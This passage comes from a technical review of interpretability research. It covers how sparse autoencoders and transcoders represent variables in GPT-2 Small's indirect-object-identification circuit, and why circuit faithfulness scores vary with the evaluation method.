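The extreme case is an SAE with one feature for each of the 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 combinations of IO, S and Pos. It would reconstruct the activations for every IOI prompt perfectly with one active feature per prompt, apart from variation unrelated to the three attributes.

A dictionary that combines IO, S and Pos into a single feature would have a lower sparsity penalty than the supervised dictionary. Suppose the vectors for IO, S and Pos have lengths 2, 2 and 1 and are at right angles. Three separate features have activations that add up to 5, while a single feature pointing along the sum of the vectors needs an activation of only $\sqrt{4+4+1} = 3$ to reconstruct the same sum.

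But this dictionary can't change one attribute alone, because swapping its only active feature replaces the whole reconstruction. It has 430 features for prompts in which Mary is the indirect object, and none represents Mary separately from the prompt's other attributes. Each has perfect precision for "the indirect object is Mary" but a recall of 1/430, so its F1 score is below 0.005.

None of the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained was large enough to do this. They report that their SAEs most resembled a milder case, in which each feature represents a small group of names and the groups overlap. Suppose one feature is active for Mary and John, and another for Mary and Anna. Together they identify Mary, and an edit could still change the name by replacing a few features. But each feature alone has a precision of 0.5 for Mary, so its F1 score is 0.67 even with perfect recall. One feature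 they examined in the output of head 9.9 covered 23 names, and another covered one.

### Absorption is a partial version of the same problem

IO and S vary independently in IOI prompts, but many concepts imply others. For example, if a word is "short", it starts with the letter S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that in such cases an SAE can learn a general feature, such as "starts with S", that unexpectedly fails to activate on some of the words it should cover.

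An SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B provides an example. One feature appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead. Compared with the first feature, the "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that information. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Once the "starts with S" part was removed from the feature's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

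Chanin and colleagues used a toy model with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. They then changed one thing, making the second feature occur only together with the first. The SAE's first feature switched off whenever the second was present, and the direction of its second feature became the sum of both. This lowers the penalty, just as the combination features do. Two separate features of length one give a penalty of 2, while one feature along their sum gives $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

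In ordinary feature splitting, a broad feature divides into recognisable parts. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L", and they don't consider such a split necessarily a problem. Absorption is more troublesome for circuits because a circuit that includes the "starts with S" feature looks complete but fails on "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including top-k SAEs, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

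### Why general text makes it harder

An SAE's loss is an average over its training data, so if a vector is present on a fraction $p$ of the tokens, the saving calculated above becomes $p\,(r - \lambda/2)^2$. Each name is the indirect object in about one of every 216 IOI prompts. That role is far rarer in web text, so an SAE trained on web text reduces its loss very little by learning a feature for it.

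The general-text SAEs also had less capacity for the IOI task. They had 8,192 features per location, but many were almost never active. The rest had to cover everything the head does on web text, and only some of them were active on IOI prompts.

The SAEs with frozen random directions probably did about as well as these SAEs at editing because they could still learn from IOI prompts when to activate each direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also found that good scores need not depend on learned directions. On real language-model activations, its partly frozen SAEs matched fully trained ones in reconstruction, interpretability, probing and causal editing. The paper suggests that an encoder can do well by selecting from a large set of nearly random directions.

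### Tests with thousands of known features

The toy models are small, and each was built to show one effect. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small. Each activation is a weighted sum of the known features' directions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only if its more general parent does.

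In one experiment, researchers trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 features, and scored every SAE feature as a detector of the known feature closest to it in direction. The best average F1 score was about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs did not fully separate.

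Matryoshka SAEs scored highest. They compute the reconstruction loss several times, first using only the first part of the dictionary, then larger parts, up to the whole. Because the first features have to reconstruct the activations on their own, they tend to represent common, general concepts. Matryoshka SAEs also had the directions closest to the known ones, despite reconstructing activations poorly.

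Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one after another, reconstructed best but recovered the known features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between the known directions, these SAEs explained more variance while their features got worse. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right variables.

In a variation of the test that is relevant to occlusion, the strength of each feature varied more from one activation to the next. The F1 scores of all SAEs fell because weak occurrences of a feature were hard to tell apart from interference. This result applies to weak occurrences, not to features that are always weaker than others, as S is in head 10.0.

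### What has helped, and by what measure

| Change | Measured improvement | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training on IOI prompts | better reconstruction and editing on IOI | occlusion and over-splitting both occur in these SAEs |
| Gated or top-k SAE | more accurate edits of IO and Pos | Chanin and colleagues still found absorption in top-k SAEs |
| Larger dictionary | S names found in head 10.0 rise from 5% to 10% at λ = 1.0 | more absorption |
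| More active features | higher recall | lower precision |
| Matryoshka SAE | best F1 score and directions on synthetic data | worse reconstruction, and still below classifiers trained with labels |

Matryoshka SAEs also do well on real language models, ranking highest on the SAEBench benchmark when a moderate number of features is active, according to *HiPACE* (2026). None of these results shows that a newer design prevents occlusion. The detailed search in head 10.0 used SAEs with a penalty on activations, and the later comparison of gated and top-k SAEs did not include edits of S.

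### Has the SAE failed, or is the label wrong?

The evidence suggests that occlusion comes from the SAE, since GPT-2 does use S in these queries. In the preprint, edits of S in the name movers' queries failed even when the search could choose any features. This makes it less likely that the SAE encoded S in groups of names that a search for individual names would miss.

The Pos features are more ambiguous. Makelov and colleagues say that a two-valued variable may not belong to the sparsest description of the model's activations, so an SAE that splits Pos hasn't necessarily failed. Their toy model shows that SAEs can split a variable that has only two values, so a split is not evidence that GPT-2 stores more than two. But the toy model doesn't explain why similar Pos features appeared in separate training runs. Its noise is the same in every direction, so there is no reason for SAEs to divide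 a cloud one way rather than another. The repeated pattern in GPT-2 suggests that the prompts within each name order differ systematically.

GPT-2 seems to have a direction for name order that is shared across names, and the SAE divides it up, perhaps because the SAE also reconstructs other information in the same queries. If GPT-2 instead stored name order separately for each name, a supervised dictionary that allowed for this should have produced different reconstructions from the simpler dictionary. But their reconstructions agreed on at least 91% of the variance for every type of head and activation.

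Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the assumption that models store concepts as directions, because SAEs fail even on synthetic data built so that every feature is a single direction. This result shows that SAEs can fail when the assumption is true, but not that the assumption is true of GPT-2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts in real models may not be single directions. The start years in the greater-than task, which lie along a curve, may be an example.

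## Are dictionary features better circuit units than neurons or other directions?

Dictionaries can split some variables and miss others, and comparisons so far don't show that neurons or other directions are worse circuit units. In a 2023 test on IOI, redirecting a model's answer took fewer changes to SAE features than to principal components. Later tests on larger models compared SAE features with stronger alternatives. SAE features gave no better control over known variables than the ordinary dimensions of the residual stream, and circuits of MLP neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features. Dictionary features are still easier to interpret in some respects, especially when they represent narrow concepts.

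These studies measure different things. Sparsity is how few units a circuit needs, interpretability is whether someone can tell what a unit responds to, and causal control is whether changing the units changes the output as intended. For example, replacing all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream at every token gives full control over what the later layers do, but it isn't sparse and explains nothing.

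### Fewer changes than principal components

Cunningham and colleagues tested SAE features on IOI in layer 11 of the residual stream of the 24-layer Pythia-410M. They ran the model on a sentence but set some of the features to the values they take when the sentence has a different indirect object. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting output and the model's normal output on the changed sentence.

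They used the search procedure from ACDC on 50 examples to decide which features to change first. They did the same for principal components, which are perpendicular directions, each chosen to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. Reaching a given divergence took fewer changes and smaller edits with SAE features than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage.

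SAE edits can only come so close to the target, however. Changing every feature gives

$$x' = \hat{x}_{\text{copy}} + \varepsilon_{\text{original}}$$

which still contains the original sentence's error term. Dictionaries with a higher sparsity penalty reconstructed activations less accurately, and their edits stopped further from the target. Changing all 1,024 principal components at every token would replace the whole activation, so the divergence would fall to zero. SAE features are therefore better for a small edit, and principal components for a complete one.

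Principal components are also a fairly weak alternative, because they aren't chosen for their relevance to a task. The IOI test did not include MLP neurons or directions learned from labels. It also ranked features by their effect on the output, so it doesn't show whether the chosen features represented names.

Cunningham and colleagues measured interpretability separately. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other text. In early layers, SAE features scored much higher than principal components and single dimensions of the residual stream, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Single dimensions were no easier to interpret than random directions.

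### Directions trained for their effect

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labelled interventions to find directions. A researcher chooses a variable, such as the position of the repeated name, and collects pairs of prompts. For each pair, the researcher works out what the model should output on the first prompt if only that variable had its value from the second. DAS then looks for a subspace that produces this output when its contents are copied across:

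$$h' = h_1 + QQ^{\top}(h_2 - h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations on the two prompts, and the columns of $Q$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one. Training adjusts these directions until the model's outputs match the expected ones as closely as possible.

Suppose the activations are (1, 2) and (4, 1), and $Q$ has the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The difference between the activations is (3, −1), and its component along that direction is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. The edit adds (0.6, 0.8) to the first activation and gives (1.6, 2.8). The part of the first activation at right angles to the direction stays the same.

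Makelov and colleagues also use labels to build their supervised dictionaries, but compute them by averaging activations. DAS directly optimises a direction's effect on the output, which makes it powerful but riskier. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that a direction found this way can change the output through a normally inactive pathway.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared DAS with other units in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). For ordinary dimensions, principal components and SAE features, they trained a mask to select which units to copy from the second prompt. Every method except copying the whole activation therefore used labels, but only DAS used them to create the directions.

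For IOI, they looked for the position and token signals in the outputs of GPT-2 Small's four S-inhibition heads. They refitted the formula of Wang and colleagues to their own prompts and got

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 0.048 + 2.005\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.768\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

They then compared this prediction with the model's logit difference after each intervention. The scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

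| Units | Position | Token |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Selected dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Selected principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The last row uses their split of whole heads, with 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 for position and 8.10 for the token. But head 8.10 seems to carry position too, since adding it to heads 7.3 and 7.9 lowered the position error from 5.42 to 3.08. If the heads carry both signals, it makes sense that units smaller than a head do better.

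The smaller units differ only slightly, especially for position, and all the errors are large. A mean squared error of 2.08 means a typical error of about 1.44, nearly as large as the 1.54 change in the formula's prediction when the token signal is reversed. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the formula makes the same prediction for every prompt with the same signals.

The table has no row for SAE features because Mueller and colleagues did not score them on IOI. They concluded that SAE features are no better than neurons from tests on science questions, simple multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and facts about cities, using public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They call any single dimension of an activation vector a "neuron", and the neurons in this comparison are dimensions of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

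On these tasks, the score is the share of interventions that lead to the expected output. For the answer to science questions in Gemma-2-2B, the average score across layers was 88% for DAS, 82% for selected dimensions, 78% for principal components, 70% for SAE features and 63% for the whole activation. SAE features appear in 16 comparisons across the models and variables. When scores were averaged over layers, selected dimensions beat SAE features in all 16, and DAS scored highest in 15. When each method used its best layer, SAE features beat selected dimensions in three comparisons, by one percentage point each time.

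Part of the SAEs' disadvantage may come from the error term. As in the test by Cunningham and colleagues, an edit leaves the original prompt's error in place, so it can't change any information stored there. The scores also don't depend on how many units a mask selects. A mask over ordinary dimensions might score well by selecting hundreds, which would show good control but not a sparse representation.

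The best units for control may not be fixed directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers later entries to the benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that use non-linear functions to find variables.

### The case for MLP neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues published *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which challenged the assumption that neuron circuits have to be large. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have", not "has". They selected the units that seemed most important on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs.

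They measured faithfulness with the formula that Marks and colleagues used, and also completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is everything outside the circuit. A good circuit has faithfulness near 1 and completeness near 0. Completeness near 0 means the model can't do the task without the circuit. This test detects circuits that work alone but omit other units that could do the same job.

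Two choices made the neuron circuits small. The first was to use MLP neuron activations instead of the dimensions of the MLP's output, the baseline in earlier work. Each neuron has its own non-linear function, but its contribution to the output is usually spread over thousands of dimensions, so a single active neuron can look like thousands of active units there. Using neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, although they were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

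The other choice was the method for estimating a unit's importance. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages the gradient over several points between the unit's values on the two prompts:

$$\text{score}(v) \approx \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v^{(i)}}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference between the two values. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs only one gradient. RelP holds attention weights, normalisation factors and parts of the MLP's non-linear function constant, and computes the gradient in this simplified model. It also corrects for double counting in Llama's MLPs, whose neurons multiply two numbers together. If these are 2 and 3, the neuron's value is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 twice. RelP halves the gradients so that the total is 6 again.

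With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP only slightly improved the results for those SAEs. Arora and colleagues also found that neurons were competitive with SAE features in Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters, and that larger SAEs did not make the circuits much smaller.

This seems to contradict the 2024 greater-than result, in which a few transcoder features outperformed the same number of neurons in GPT-2 Small's MLP 10. But that study's method of selecting and ablating neurons may have put them at a disadvantage. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and set the others to their average activations, though they did not test greater-than. GPT-2's MLPs also lack the multiplication step in Llama's, which they suggest may help keep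 neurons sparse.

The two studies also used different dictionaries, since Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows that this can matter, using a model whose MLP output is by design a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder trained on this model had an error 3.8 times lower than an SAE's, and the average cosine similarity between the known vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher. A tie between neurons and SAE features therefore doesn't imply that neurons would also tie with transcoder features.

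It is also unclear whether neurons would do as well on IOI, because RelP holds attention weights fixed and could therefore miss neurons that change where a head attends. The final faithfulness and completeness tests use the original model, so they would reveal such an omission but not correct it.

A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

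The neurons' descriptions can also be confusing. One neuron important for subject-verb agreement has strongly negative activations on English plural subjects, while its positive activations seem to mark plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Its automatic description mentions the Portuguese word "podem" for positive activations and "direct references to objects or concepts" for negative ones, neither of which makes its role in English agreement clear.

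But individual neurons can have strong and understandable effects. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found groups of neurons for Texas, capitals and the answer "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model output capitals of other states. On most of their 50 questions, changing one neuron's activation made the model output the state instead of its capital.

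Transcoder features can show the same intermediate step. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. The groups included one for the state or country in 97 of 100 such questions, and suppressing that group made the right answer less likely.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons directly with transcoder features in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026). They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and set the rest to zero, so that the MLP itself worked like a small transcoder. Which units did better depended on the measure:

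| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | neurons better, after a trained linear correction |
| Reconstruction of the MLP's output | transcoders better |
| Predicting known concepts from a few units | neurons equal or better |
| Units active on particular two-word phrases | transcoders 75.6%, neurons close to 0% |
| Interpretability at the strongest activations | about equal |
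| Interpretability over the whole range of activations | transcoders better |

Without the linear correction, the neurons did worse than transcoders on both KL divergence and reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output, so the corrected neurons had an advantage on KL divergence. Even so, the result shows that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily bring a model's predictions closer to the original.

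They also found that many transcoder features resemble single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

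Neuron features were also more reproducible than other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting values. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, roughly 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in another run, compared with about 2,200 of the roughly 24,000 others. In a transcoder with a million features, however, about half of the 22,000 features with a close match were not neuron features, so their claim that only neuron features recur is too strong for large dictionaries.

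If the same is true of GPT-2 Small, some of the MLP 10 features in the greater-than study may be close copies of neurons, and comparing those features with neurons would partly mean comparing neurons with themselves. But the 13 transcoders studied were for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Features can also be more selective than the neurons they match. In one layer, the typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, which may make the feature easier to interpret.

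### A clear label for the wrong explanation

A feature can be easy to label but explain little about why a model behaves as it does. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used SAE features to study where GPT-2 Small fails at IOI. They ran 300 prompts, recorded the features in the residual stream before layer 8, and looked for features that were more active when the model failed.

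In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study, the model succeeded on 79.7% of the prompts, compared with 99.3% in the study by Wang and colleagues, who compared only the scores of the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a success only if the first word the model generated was the right name, so continuing with "the" counted as a failure. Some of their failures may therefore be unrelated to choosing between the two names.

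The feature most closely associated with failure was on average 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Its automatically generated label refers to encryption and security keys. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", compared with 7.5% of the others, which suggested that it might be confusing house keys with cryptographic keys.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation by removing the feature from all 45 prompts. The number of correct answers fell from three to two, so the feature did not cause the failures, at least not by itself. They had averaged its activation over the last three tokens of each prompt. In a prompt ending with "the keys to", those tokens include "keys", so the feature may simply indicate that the word is there.

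The SAE also didn't make failures easier to predict. A classifier that used the 100 features most strongly associated with failure had an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.929 for one that used the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with five random seeds, the model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts in every set, but the feature most strongly associated with failure was the same as in the original set in only one of the five. This is not very surprising, since the ten strongest features in the original set had almost equal scores.

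The audit shows that features can help researchers notice patterns, such as the strong effect of the choice of object on GPT-2's performance. It tests a correlation with failure and one attempt at control, but it doesn't test whether SAE features can describe the IOI circuit.

In a project described on the forum LessWrong, David's team tested whether connections between features can explain a prediction. They applied the method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 Small, using five short prompts, none from IOI. For each prompt, they found the feature with the largest estimated effect on the prediction, then traced which earlier features influenced it.

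The top feature matched the model's most likely next word in only two of the five cases: a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". The team used a strict standard for matches. After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted the surnames of various people called Michael, but the team did not count this as a match for "Jordan".

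The connections were less informative than the features. In both successful cases, the strongest influences from earlier layers were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. At least two of these three features were the same in both cases. Features that appear regardless of the prompt can't explain why the model predicts a parenthesis in one case and "question" in the other. Neuron circuits can have a similar problem, and Arora and colleagues manually removed 12 neurons that were active on almost every input.

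David concludes that SAEs trained on separate parts of a model can't form complete explanations, and that dictionaries spanning several layers are probably necessary. Five prompts are too few to establish this, and the team didn't try a cross-layer transcoder or neurons on the same prompts. They also didn't contrast each prompt with a similar one that has a different answer. Most work on IOI relies on such contrasts, which help remove influences unrelated to the choice of answer.

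## How reliable are the known circuits as a standard of comparison?

The published IOI circuit is a good guide to which heads GPT-2 Small uses, and its 26 heads have held up when researchers changed the prompts. The account of how those heads solve the task has held up less well. The circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, and it can exceed 100% or fall below zero. A feature circuit may therefore be right where it disagrees with the published circuit, or share its mistakes where the two agree. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by using small networks whose circuits are fully known. In one such network, a cross-layer transcoder matched the model's outputs perfectly but misrepresented how the model computes them.

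### Backup heads can outrank the heads they back up

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers only after knocking out the main ones, because the backups compensate for the loss. This makes single ablations misleading. In a standard example from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so a test that removes only her throw suggests that it had no effect.

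Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, applied this idea to IOI. They gave a set of heads $M$ the activations from another prompt $a'$ and measured how far the logit difference $Y$ fell. Meanwhile they held some later components $W$ at their values on the original prompt $a$, so that these could not compensate:

$$\text{effect} = Y\big(a, M(a), W(a)\big) - Y\big(a, M(a'), W(a)\big)$$

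The backups had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14 when scored alone, with nothing held fixed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over many choices of $M$ and $W$, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

A dictionary method that ranks heads by single ablations could thus rank the backups first and look wrong when compared with the published circuit. A method that ablates nothing, like that of Ge and colleagues, will tend to omit them. The first method identifies heads that would change the answer if removed, while the second identifies heads that the answer normally passes through.

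The published list is probably also incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads $K$ from their circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compared the remaining logit differences $F$:

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

If the circuit contained everything the model uses, this gap would always be small. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them. They also skipped some planned checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. An extra head in a feature circuit could therefore be either an error or part of the mechanism that the original study missed.

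### One circuit, several scores

Three studies measured the published IOI circuit's logit difference and got quite different results:

| Study | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3.56 | 3.10 | 87% |
| Conmy and colleagues | 4.11 | 3.24 | 79% |
| O'Neill and Bui | 3.55 | 4.11 | 116% |

The last figure is in doubt, but the methods differ enough that the results could really disagree. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and kept each circuit head intact only at its own position in the sentence. O'Neill and Bui used activations from corrupted prompts and kept the circuit heads intact at every position. With all heads corrupted, their logit difference was −3.55, compared with 3.55 for the intact model. This suggests that their corrupted prompts favoured the wrong name, whereas the three-name prompts that Wang and colleagues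 averaged over favour neither. Under the formula of Marks and colleagues, −3.55 would count as 0%, and the score of 116% would become 108%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested such choices systematically. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. They then varied the test of the IOI circuit:

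- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores.
- Prompts in which the repeated name came first and those in which it came second gave systematically different scores.
- Using more prompts to compute the averages raised the scores.

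The score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before computing a percentage, or computes a percentage for each prompt and averages those. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower score on the real data too. Their circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

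Some of these choices have a right answer. A circuit defined by connections at particular positions should be tested on those connections and positions. Miller and colleagues find it worrying that this version of the test, which best fits the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%. Other choices, such as the type of ablation, depend on the question being studied. Zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply that too. Mean ablation keeps that information, so it tests only how the model chooses between names.

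Feature circuits have the same problem. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one feature circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. With more features in the circuit, the score approached 1, but not steadily. Scores from different papers therefore can't show whether circuits of features or circuits of heads are more faithful.

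Faithfulness also doesn't measure how much the intact model depends on the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure how much removing the circuit hurts performance on its task, and subtract the average damage to other tasks. Without the subtraction, a circuit could score well just by containing heads that the model needs for almost everything.

### Prompts that repeat both names

According to the published account, GPT-2 finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one. This method should fail if both names occur twice, as when the prompt mentions that Mary was happy before "John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues tried similar prompts, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. They did not test the circuit itself on these prompts.

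Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, did so with 200 prompts of each kind. They also used prompts in which "Mary" occurs three times:

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model's logit difference | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
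| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The published circuit did better than the model on prompts that the circuit should have been unable to solve. On prompts where "Mary" appeared three times, the circuit's faithfulness was 2.59.

The test itself caused this. In the published circuit, the second "John" is the only repeated name with a path through the duplicate token and induction heads. Testing the circuit ablates all other paths, including the one from the second "Mary". The circuit then has no information that "Mary" is also repeated, so it always suppresses "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking", after the label S2 for the second "John", and stress that the full model doesn't work this way.

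They then searched for new circuits with the original path patching method and found no new heads. The circuit for two occurrences of "Mary" had the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 more from the second "Mary". The circuit for three occurrences needed 20 extra connections. The added connections brought the circuits closer to the model, with faithfulness of 0.77 and 0.78.

The list of heads therefore applies more generally than the explanation of how they work. When both names repeat, the S-inhibition heads receive signals about both, so something else must lead the model to the right one. Previous token head 2.2, which mostly attends to whichever name comes first, may play a part. Both the model and the new circuit did better when "Mary" came first. Nainani and colleagues left the rest of the mechanism to later work. Their example prompts join the names with "and",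 so the study does not separate the effect of name order from that of the relation to "and" that Kissane and colleagues found.

### Circuits with and without positions

A manually mapped circuit usually specifies the word at which each head acts, but most automatic methods add up a connection's importance over all words. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting errors. A connection that scores +100 at one word and −95 at another totals only 5, so an important connection can look irrelevant. And a connection that scores 3 at each of ten words totals 30, so it ranks above one that scores 20 at a single decisive word.

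They measured both effects on IOI in GPT-2 Small by comparing the top 1% of connections under different ways of adding up the scores. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of these connections, while using different prompts changed 3.9%. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Haklay and colleagues therefore scored each connection separately at each position, including connections through which an attention head reads from an earlier word. On both IOI and greater-than, the resulting circuits were much smaller for the same faithfulness, measured as the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model predict the same next token. On greater-than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections.

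The result also depends on how researchers divide up the prompt. To combine prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues had a language model group words with the same role. For the greater-than task, the language model put all four digits of the start year in one group, and small circuits were less faithful than with a human grouping that separated the century from the last two digits. When the researchers also gave the language model information about which tokens influenced GPT-2 most, it made the same separation, and the difference disappeared. Two circuits that describe the same mechanism can therefore differ greatly in size because researchers counted positions differently.

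### Why agreement can mislead

Researchers who compare a feature circuit with a published one usually know what they hope to find, as Ge and colleagues did with IOI and Dunefsky and colleagues did with greater-than. Labelling a feature by hand takes judgement, so a researcher who expects a feature for repeated names may accept a loose match. The original circuits are open to the same criticism. Haklay and colleagues say that manual circuit discovery is prone to human bias, and point out that strong attention to a word doesn't prove that the model's answer depends on it.

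Choosing among several dictionaries makes an accidental match more likely. Suppose each dictionary has a 10% chance of seeming to match the known circuit by accident. With ten independent dictionaries, the chance of at least one such match is about 65%. In real studies, Makelov and colleagues chose among many SAEs, O'Neill and Bui among kinds of negative prompts, and Goodfire among features. The studies disclose these choices. The 65% is only an illustration of the risk, because checkpoints from one training run are far from independent.

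Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that manually mapped circuits may be incomplete or include connections that correlate with the behaviour without causing it. A dictionary study that uses the same prompts can reproduce these errors. For example, a feature labelled "first of two names" would have seemed correct on the original IOI templates.

### Networks with a built-in circuit

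Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from a known program. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The circuit is certain, but the network is unlike a trained one, since most of its weights are zero and none of its features are in superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary-looking transformers to follow known circuits. Their collection has 86 models, including one for a simplified version of IOI.

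The training uses interventions. For a pair of inputs $b$ and $s$, the researchers run the intended circuit on $b$ but give one of its variables the value it has on $s$. They do the same to the matching part of the transformer, and the loss penalises any difference between the two outputs. This alone would allow other parts of the transformer to do some of the work unnoticed. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second loss for every component $V$ outside the intended circuit:

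$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \text{output on } b \text{ with } V \text{ taken from } s\Big)$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. This loss rises when a component outside the circuit changes the answer, so the transformer learns not to rely on such components.

These models gave a clearer ranking of automatic methods than the published circuits had. For example, ACDC did better than node-level subnetwork probing, with a p-value of about 0.0004. However, Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs. Each model performs only one task, and they thought this involved too few features to produce superposition. The IOI model also can't test whether a method finds the right head within a layer, because each of its three steps (duplicate detection, S-inhibition and name moving) corresponds to a whole layer.

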